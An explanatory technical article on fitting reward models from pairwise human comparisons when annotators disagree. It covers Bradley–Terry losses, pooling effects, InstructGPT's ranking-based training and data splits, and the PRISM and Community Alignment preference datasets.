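# Learning heterogeneous human preferences from pairwise comparisons with multiple annotators

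## How a reward model is learned from many people's comparisons

Developers of AI language models rely on human judgement to teach a model which answers people like. They usually collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses between two responses to the same prompt. A laboratory gathers thousands of these choices from people called annotators and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. However, annotators disagree, and some of their disagreements persist over time. For example, one person may consistently prefer warm responses while another prefers brief ones. Researchers call these stable differences heterogeneous preferences, and they study how to collect and model comparisons from many annotators without averaging the differences away.

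The statistics behind reward models are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone worked out how to measure things from paired judgements, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the equation that most reward models still use. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced the same equation in 1929 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

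### What one record holds

A record needs a prompt, two responses and a choice. For the study of disagreement it also needs an annotator ID, a non-identifying label that shows which comparisons came from the same person. Two invented records might look like this:

| Annotator ID | Prompt | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do? | A sympathetic reply with two general suggestions | A dry list of legal steps and deadlines | A |
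| 052 | Same prompt | Same response | Same response | B |

Without the annotator IDs in the first column, the two rows contradict each other. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that these IDs are easy to obtain, since whoever collected the comparisons already had them.

The format of real comparison records varies a little. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. For text, many projects use a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers have often reduced those answers to a plain A or B before training, according to Lambert's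 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this by having the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

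A comparison shows which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much. Zhao and colleagues ended up using ratings on which the experts agreed to anchor the scale, and comparisons to set the order. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) goes further and argues for training on numbers directly. Its five annotators put a willingness-to-pay figure on more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and these figures carried more signal than choices alone. The annotators said this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. The paper acknowledges that merging the figures across annotators brings back the problem of each annotator using their own scale, which is a serious drawback when there are many annotators.

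### From choices to scores

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a single reward means nothing by itself. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

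To fit the rewards, developers minimise a log loss. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, an annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and one who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average loss. For one pair that many people have judged, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share who chose it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, which lets it score responses that nobody has compared.

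Since only differences between scores are meaningful, researchers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would get 50% on average. A correct prediction counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore also calls for checks on calibration and on how the trained system behaves.

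The formula extends to rankings of three or more responses, but it forces all the responses into one order. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example that no set of scores can reproduce.

Two training methods use the comparisons. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to comparisons, and adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used RLHF to improve summaries of Reddit posts. DPO, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and defines the reward as β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y after prompt x, π₀ is the same probability under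 the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. DPO uses this reward in the same Bradley–Terry loss. DPO is simpler to run, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that it shares RLHF's problem of whose preferences count. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

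### What pooling does

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice as fitting one reward model to all annotators' judgements together. Such a model, called a pooled reward model here, is not given annotator IDs.

Suppose half the annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half choose A 10% of the time. A's reward is then 2.2 points higher than B's for the first half and 2.2 points lower for the second. In the pooled data A wins 50% of comparisons, so a model fitted to that data minimizes its loss by giving A and B equal rewards, which matches none of the annotators' preferences. If every annotator had been indifferent and chosen at random, the result would have been the same 50% and the same model.

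On this pair, the pooled model's pairwise accuracy is 50%. A model given each annotator's half would reach 90%, and its average loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.33. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

Barreto and colleagues use a closer split to show the effect on the finished model's users. Suppose 51% of users prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of users every time. Sampling the answers in proportion to their popularity fails everyone about half the time (49% of the time for the majority, 51% for the minority). A system that chose its answer based on who was asking could satisfy everyone. More generally, they show that choosing a response after learning who the user is never does worse on average than choosing before.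 The gain disappears when everyone prefers the same response, so the case for treating people separately depends on how much their preferences differ.

The pooled score also depends on who the annotators are. If the laboratory in the earlier example had recruited 70% of its annotators, rather than half, from the group that likes A, then A would have won 66% of comparisons and the pooled model would have put it ahead by about 0.7, even though nobody's preferences had changed. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* denies that pooling recovers a neutral "human preference". Pooling is one aggregation rule, meaning a way to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, reward or policy. Another is Copeland's method from voting theory, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Developers who pool may not realise that they have chosen a rule.

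### Random error and stable difference

So far each group has had a stable preference, but people also contradict themselves, and a reward model should not interpret every inconsistent answer as a difference in preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes by predicting the probability of each answer. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

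*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will match themselves on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If that describes these annotators, even a perfect model of each person would reach only about 80% pairwise accuracy, and its errors would have nothing to do with heterogeneous preferences.

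Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found evidence for the stable part of disagreement by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, 82 participants saw certain pairs twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One pair split the answers almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%, so a model fitted to the pooled answers would score the two patients almost equally. But on average each participant gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, compared with about 59% expected from twenty coin tosses, which shows that most of the split came from differences between people. Choices about kidneys may well be steadier than choices between two chatbot replies, so the 86.4% figure should not be assumed for language-model data, but the same method could be used to measure stability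 there.

Annotators also disagree for other reasons. *Hidden Consensus* lists ambiguous wording and differing interpretations alongside differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference, because annotators had to choose something. It recommends that researchers consider how much signal an answer carries before deciding how to aggregate it.

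Asking everyone the same question many times is expensive. Annotator IDs let us separate slips from stable preferences indirectly, because a stable preference should show up across different prompts, while a slip in one comparison does little to predict the next. If annotator 017 picks the warmer response in forty of fifty pairs, chance is a poor explanation.

### Three responses to difference

One response is to combine the preferences using a deliberately chosen aggregation rule. The rule might maximise average satisfaction or protect the group the model serves worst. All users still get the same model, which is simple to deploy and may be what a public service needs. *Hidden Consensus* warns that such a method can take account of diversity and still collapse several acceptable answers into one.

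Another approach is to model each person. A personalised reward model gives a score that depends on the person as well as on the prompt and response, so A can score above B for annotator 017 and below it for 052. A mixture model is a coarser version that assumes each annotator belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own rewards, as in the 90/10 example. People who were not in the training data are harder to model, so researchers distinguish seen annotators from unseen ones. They usually fit the model to an unseen annotator using a few of that person's comparisons, called an adaptation set.

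The last approach is to separate the criteria, such as accuracy, warmth or length, that a single choice mixes together. Suppose both annotators of the landlord question agree that response A is one point warmer than B and one point poorer in legal detail. Annotator 017 gives warmth a weight of 3 and detail a weight of 0.8, so A leads by 2.2 and 017 chooses it 90% of the time. Annotator 052 has the reverse weights and chooses it 10% of the time. They rate the two responses identically and disagree only about how much each criterion matters, but this can't be seen once their choices are pooled. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* computes its reward as a weighted sum of about a dozen criteria, with the same weights for everybody. Letting the weights differ from person to person would make it a personalised reward model.

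## InstructGPT and the many pairs that come from one prompt

In the comparisons described so far, one annotator chose between two responses. Annotators often judge several responses to a prompt in one sitting, and developers turn those judgements into many pairs. A dataset of a million pairs may therefore hold far fewer than a million judgements. This affects how a reward model should be trained and tested, and how much researchers can learn from the pairs about any one annotator. Three OpenAI projects between 2019 and 2022 set the pattern for later work.

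### From best-of-four to full rankings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses. An annotator who has already read a long prompt can judge two more responses with little extra effort. The loss was −log(exp(r(best)) / Σ exp(r(i))), where the sum is over all four responses. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a choice among four. The annotator's choice does not show how they would rank the other three responses.

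The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs. It drew on Reddit posts, which often end with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept 123,169 posts, about two-thirds on relationships. Without seeing the post, annotators first wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. The released data contain 64,832 comparisons. In roughly 44% of them, one summary was the poster's own, and in roughly 41%, both came from the same model. Usually only one annotator judged each pair.

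InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how it was built. Annotators saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked all of them. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

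### One ranking, many pairs

These pairs are not independent. Six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders. Once we know that an annotator ranked A over B, B over C and C over D, the other three pairs follow. With nine responses, the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. All the pairs also share an annotator and a prompt, so if the annotator misread the prompt, the mistake may affect every pair.

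Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in K−1 pairs, so with nine responses per prompt, the model could train on the same response in eight separate updates during that pass. Their reward model overfitted quickly whenever it went through the data more than once, and shuffling caused similar repetition within one pass. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also saw overfitting after one pass in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with just one pair per prompt and a model more than ten times as large, so rankings are not the only cause.

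The solution was to keep all of a prompt's pairs together in one batch, so that they contribute to a single update. For one prompt x the loss is

loss(x) = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs, y_w is the response the annotator ranked higher and y_l the one ranked lower. Suppose the model gives four responses the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, in the same order as the annotator's ranking. Three pairs differ by 1 and add 0.31 each, two differ by 2 and add 0.13 each, and one differs by 3 and adds 0.05. The total is 1.24, and dividing by six gives 0.21.

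Batching removes the repeated updates, and the division controls how much each prompt counts. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would have six times as many terms in the loss as a prompt with four. A batch in InstructGPT held 64 prompts, or up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The new arrangement greatly improved accuracy and log loss on validation data.

It also saved computation. The model needs only one forward pass (one run of the text through the network) per response, and each pair can then be compared by subtracting one score from the other. For K = 9, that is nine passes. Processing each pair separately would take 36 passes by Ouyang and colleagues' count, which assumes one pass per pair, or 72 if each response in a pair needs its own pass.

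The overlap between pairs also matters when studying individual annotators. Annotator 017 chose the warmer response in forty of fifty pairs, which is strong evidence of a stable preference if the pairs come from fifty prompts. The evidence is weaker if they come from only five prompts, with five responses ranked for each, because a couple of unusual prompts could then sway the result.

The same caution applies to test results. A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent pairs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on two pairs from the same prompt. If ρ were 0.3, then 3,600 pairs from 100 nine-response prompts would count as about 313 independent pairs.

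### Keeping the test separate from the training data

Pairwise accuracy is only informative if the test comparisons are new to the model, and rankings make it easy to mistakenly hold out individual pairs instead of whole prompts. Suppose a dataset has four ranked responses per prompt, which give six pairs, and a random 10% of all pairs are held out. For each held-out pair, the chance that the other five pairs from its prompt are also held out is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so almost every test prompt also appears in training.

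The training pairs may even imply the answer to a held-out pair, as A over B and B over C imply A over C. In this example, about 43% of held-out pairs follow from training pairs in this way, and a model could get them right by memorising a score for each text. If it also got 70% of the rest right, its measured accuracy would be 0.43 × 100% + 0.57 × 70% = 83%. On new prompts, its accuracy might be only 70%.

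Splitting by prompt prevents this. For the summarisation data, OpenAI removed nearly 20,000 duplicate posts and then held out about 5% of the rest. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user ID, since one person may submit many variants of a request. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 from each user.

Those user IDs identify the OpenAI customers who wrote prompts, not the roughly 40 hired contractors who ranked the responses. The split ensured that no customer had prompts in both the training and validation data, but the same contractor could rank responses in both. The contractors also wrote about a fifth of the reward model's training prompts.

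Researchers who care about differences between people have to decide separately whether the prompts and the annotators in a test should be new:

| | Seen annotators | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Seen prompts | How well the model fills in missing pairs for people and questions it knows; memory can inflate the result | How far newcomers agree with scores learned from other people's answers to the same questions |
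| Unseen prompts | Whether what the model learned about these people carries over to new questions, as it must for a returning user | Whether the model works for a new person with a new question |

InstructGPT's split by customer tests unseen prompts with seen annotators. Testing unseen prompts with unseen annotators leaves less data for training, because researchers have to remove every record with a held-out prompt or a held-out annotator. If they hold out 20% of prompts and 20% of annotators, and annotators are spread evenly over prompts, 64% of the records remain for training and only 4% have both a new prompt and a new annotator. A personalised reward model also needs an adaptation set from each new annotator before it can be tested on that person's preferences.

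Ouyang and colleagues ran one experiment on unseen annotators. They divided their contractors into five groups and, for each group, trained a reward model on the other four and tested it on the group left out. Pairwise accuracy was 69.6% for unseen annotators and 72.4% for seen ones. Most comparisons had only one annotator, so the unseen annotators had mostly ranked responses that were not in the model's training data.

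The researchers took the small gap as evidence that their reward models generalise to new annotators. That is fair for annotators from the same pool, but it does not show that the annotators want the same things. Without annotator IDs, a pooled reward model has little opportunity to learn individual tastes, so its accuracy should fall little when the annotators change. In the earlier 90/10 example, it would score 50% on both seen and unseen annotators, so the gap would be zero. The pool was also narrow, because OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

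Leakage can also occur between a training set and a separate benchmark. RewardBench is a public test of reward models with 2,985 tasks, each consisting of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. When Wang and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with it, their model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop is small, but it is larger than the 0.3-point lead their final model had over the next best on the leaderboard.

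A benchmark may also share an annotator with a model's training data. Wang and colleagues compared their model with Skywork-Reward on part of RewardBench. Their model was at most 2.2 points behind where people had supplied the correct answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind where GPT-4 had. Skywork-Reward's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues suggest may explain the larger gap. If they are right, Skywork-Reward had the advantage of an annotator seen in training, though that annotator was a machine.

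### What agreement rates can tell us

All three OpenAI projects reported how often two people gave the same answer:

| Data | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Researchers with annotators | 38% (positive tone), 46% (summaries) | 25% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | 72% | 50% |
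| Ouyang and colleagues | Training annotators with each other | 72.6% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out annotators with each other | 77.3% | 50% |

The last row is surprising because the held-out annotators, a separate group who produced no training data, had not taken the screening test. They may have judged easier material. Agreement rates depend on the responses as well as the annotators. In the summarisation data, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs (two outputs of the same model) to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

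The agreement rate also does not distinguish random error from heterogeneous preferences. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response in each pair but choose the other one by mistake 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 16% of annotators prefer the other response in each pair, two annotators picked at random also agree 73% of the time.

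Voting has the same ambiguity. On summaries that several annotators had compared, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* presents this as a way to get more reliable labels. A simple calculation gives nearly the same gain. If, on every pair, 83% of people, researchers included, would give the same answer, then a majority of three gives that answer 92% of the time, and agreement with a researcher rises from 72% to 78%. The result is the same whether the other 17% made mistakes or had a different preference, and if they had a different preference, voting removes a real minority view from the data.

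One example from the summarisation data looks more like a real difference in preferences. Seven annotators compared two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the post but contained an inaccuracy, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. OpenAI picked the example to illustrate this trade-off, so we cannot infer from it how common such splits are.

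Evidence on whether to filter out disagreement is mixed. For the summarisation data, leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help the reward model, and including low-confidence answers was better than omitting them. Wang and colleagues found that filtering helped. They asked for three to five annotators per pair, kept the three most similar answers, and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely. They also dropped the 22% where the average answer rounded to no preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Restoring the widely disputed pairs and using everyone's answers lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.3. However, RewardBench has one correct answer per task, so predicting what a minority prefers does not raise a reward model's score.

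### Comparing across prompts and measuring strength

The projects above only compared responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model does not require this. Comparing responses across prompts would also show whether a good answer to one prompt beats a good answer to another, which same-prompt comparisons can't determine because the model depends only on differences between scores.

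They mainly argue that people make fewer mistakes when comparing responses to different prompts, because these tend to differ more in quality than two responses that one model gives to the same prompt, and larger differences lead to fewer errors. Assuming that scores for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, they prove that comparing across prompts gives an average error rate no higher than comparing within them. In experiments with 40,000 comparisons of each kind, the cross-prompt data produced better reward models. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they consisted of the best and the worst.

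I would not assume that this carries over to people.

It may not, because the preferences came from an existing reward model with random errors added, rather than from human annotators. That model scores every response on a single scale, so it can compare advice about a landlord with a recipe. A person might find that comparison strange, and their answer might depend on which topic they care about. Cross-prompt pairs also make the data harder to split, since each pair links two prompts. Researchers would have to split the prompts before forming pairs.

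Rankings also give some evidence of how strong a preference is. An annotator who ranks nine responses probably prefers the first over the ninth more strongly than the first over the second, but InstructGPT's loss gives both pairs the same weight. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and multiplied each pair's loss by that number. This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

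*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers preference strength from indirect signs such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some people are generally slower than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Annotator IDs are useful for forming these groups, even if the finished reward model treats everyone alike.

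On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% as many comparisons. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a proxy for preference strength, which is risky when preferences are heterogeneous. In the 90/10 example, annotators split evenly between A and B, so the method would treat the preference as weak even though each half has a strong preference.

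## PRISM and Community Alignment, datasets that record who chose

Ouyang and colleagues could test their reward model on held-out contractors because OpenAI knew who had ranked what. Outside researchers rarely have that information. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, criticize the major public datasets for either using one annotator per item or merging several people's answers into one label. Two public datasets, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, keep annotator IDs. In PRISM, people write and judge their own prompts, while in part of Community Alignment, many people judge the same prompts.

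### People judging their own prompts

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person first completed a survey about their background, values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held about six conversations with AI models: two on any topic they chose, two on something connected to their values, and two on something people around them would argue about.

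The participant wrote an opening prompt and saw up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and in every later turn the participant rated two responses from that model.

The usual figure of 27,172 comparisons for PRISM counts turns, not pairs. A turn gives one pair if it has two rated responses and six if it has four. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a benchmark version that includes every pair from each turn except those with nearly equal ratings.

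Because every rating links to a profile, researchers can estimate what different people ask about, what each person likes on topics they care about, and how much the choice of participants affects the result. That effect is large. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only participants in Africa, Mistral-7B rose seven places. In the US sample, people who saw a response from the most popular model chose its response only 45% of the time.

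The drawback is that the topic changes along with the person. If annotator 017 asks about grief and annotator 052 asks about tax, a difference in their ratings could come from their tastes, their topics or the models they saw. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for near-identical prompts. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked some version of "Does God exist?", and people's preferences still differed within such clusters. But these clusters exist only where participants happened to ask similar questions, and the people in them still saw different responses.

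### People judging the same prompts

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company, which paid $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators chose the best of four responses, first for prompts the researchers supplied and then for prompts of their own. Every conversation ran for two to four turns, and the annotator wrote all the prompts after the first turn. The 2025 version of the paper reported almost 200,000 comparisons, and a second round of collection that autumn helped bring the total to 233,319.

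| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (choices or ratings within one set of responses) | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| What the annotator gives | A rating for every response | The best of four, with a written reason 44% of the time |

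Each Community Alignment choice gives only three pairs, half as many as four PRISM ratings and the same number as each best-of-four choice that Ziegler and colleagues collected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, turns 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs, which are no more independent than the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings.

The shared prompts let researchers estimate directly how much people disagree about the same responses. If five of ten annotators choose response A, its estimated support is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a real split from near-unanimity, but not 50% support from 60%. Researchers can also check whether the annotators who disagree with the majority on one prompt also disagree together on the next, which would suggest a group with its own preferences. They can also test a model on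 unseen annotators with seen prompts, a combination in the earlier grid for which PRISM has almost no data.

Zhang and colleagues call theirs the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap, apart from the safety dataset DICES. That claim is slightly overstated, because HelpSteer2 also had several annotators per item. However, Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2's original release contained only the average of five annotators' scores, and that the individual answers were released later.

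The shared prompts are also fairly uncontroversial, because Zhang and colleagues had a Llama model draft them and told it to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then usually nobody else judged the same responses. PRISM, by contrast, covers many controversial subjects, but two people rarely judged the same responses.

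### What people prefer and what models offer

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a study with 15,000 people to see whether models' responses vary enough to reveal people's preferences. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and diversity).

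The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each person 20 of them, with four responses to each prompt. One response was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

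A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score. Positions varied widely around the middle within every country, but the five countries looked similar to each other.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and a judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

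The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every time a person chose Llama's default answer. This happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so two of the four responses often expressed those values. But many of these people may have chosen the default because they liked it. Including the default choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, which would probably raise the 41%, although many people in every country remain on the survival side.

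Random error also widens the spread of people's scores. An American who saw 20 prompts would have judged about 14 on the two dimensions. After the exclusion, five or six of those choices would remain, or about three per dimension. If people with no leaning chose at random among the three curated responses, their scores over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they vary less by chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models lean one way than of how much people differ.

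### Why the candidate responses matter

Suppose somebody tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One annotator would like a reply that draws on faith, and another would like a secular one. If all four responses are secular, both annotators have to choose on some other basis, such as length or tone, and they may choose the same response. Adding more annotators or recording their IDs would not reveal the difference, because nobody had the chance to express a preference for a faith-based reply.

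The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result. Let t be how strongly a response draws on faith and w how much an annotator values that, and suppose the responses are otherwise equal. Then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(w(t_A − t_B))

When t_A = t_B, the annotator picks each reply with probability 50% whatever w is, so the choice contains no information about w. A small difference provides only a little. With w = 2, the annotator picks the more religious reply 88% of the time if the difference is 1, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.1. Estimating w equally well with the smaller difference would take about 40 times as many comparisons.

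Developers usually sample candidate responses independently from a model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a set of four such responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

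Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by prompting one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", so the model can take its earlier responses into account as it writes the later ones. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, though the prompt mentioned neither. For comparison, if a model gives a traditional answer to some prompt 4% of the time, four independent samples include at least one 15% of the time, and it would take 23 samples to reach 60%.

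Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also found that requesting several responses in one pass gives more variety at comparable quality. They measured variety in wording and reasoning steps, so their result supports the technique but doesn't show how it affects values.

### Testing whether a model can learn the missing values

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the wider choice of responses improves training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three datasets. The first had four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each prompt, the second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had four negatively correlated responses from Llama-3.3-70B for each prompt. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed it, without using PRISM's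 human ratings.

They then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, towards each value in four ways:

- showing the model ten example choices in its prompt
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses
- DPO on the chosen and rejected responses
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge scores the model's new responses

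The same judge compared each steered model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the steering made no difference. These are the results for DPO (after supervised fine-tuning) on the smaller model:

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
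| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70–90%. That summary fits traditional and survival values well, but for secular-rational values the negatively correlated data gave only 55–70%, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. Prompting with examples was less reliable than fine-tuning. When it was used to steer the smaller model towards survival values, the win rate was 43% with negatively correlated responses and 49% with PRISM's original ones.

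The same judge labels the training data and marks the results, which may seem circular. The researchers respond that the experiment tests whether training can pick up the judge's preferences, whatever they are. On 120 comparisons that they labelled by hand, the judge scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one. Because all three datasets use the same judge, its mistakes should not explain why the methods learned its preferences from one dataset and mostly failed with the others.

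This is a good defence of the negative result. If a method cannot learn the preferences of a consistent artificial annotator from some set of responses, it is unlikely to do better with inconsistent people. The positive result is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The 81% win rate measures how often GPT-4o picked the new responses as more traditional, and people who hold traditional values might disagree with those choices. The test also covers only two dimensions, and people may differ more over humour, bluntness or length.

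### Limits of the data

In Community Alignment, the first turn of each conversation has three negatively correlated responses and one default, and later turns have four negatively correlated ones. All of them come from Llama-3.3-70B, so the dataset only covers preferences among the kinds of response that one model produces when prompted for diverse values.

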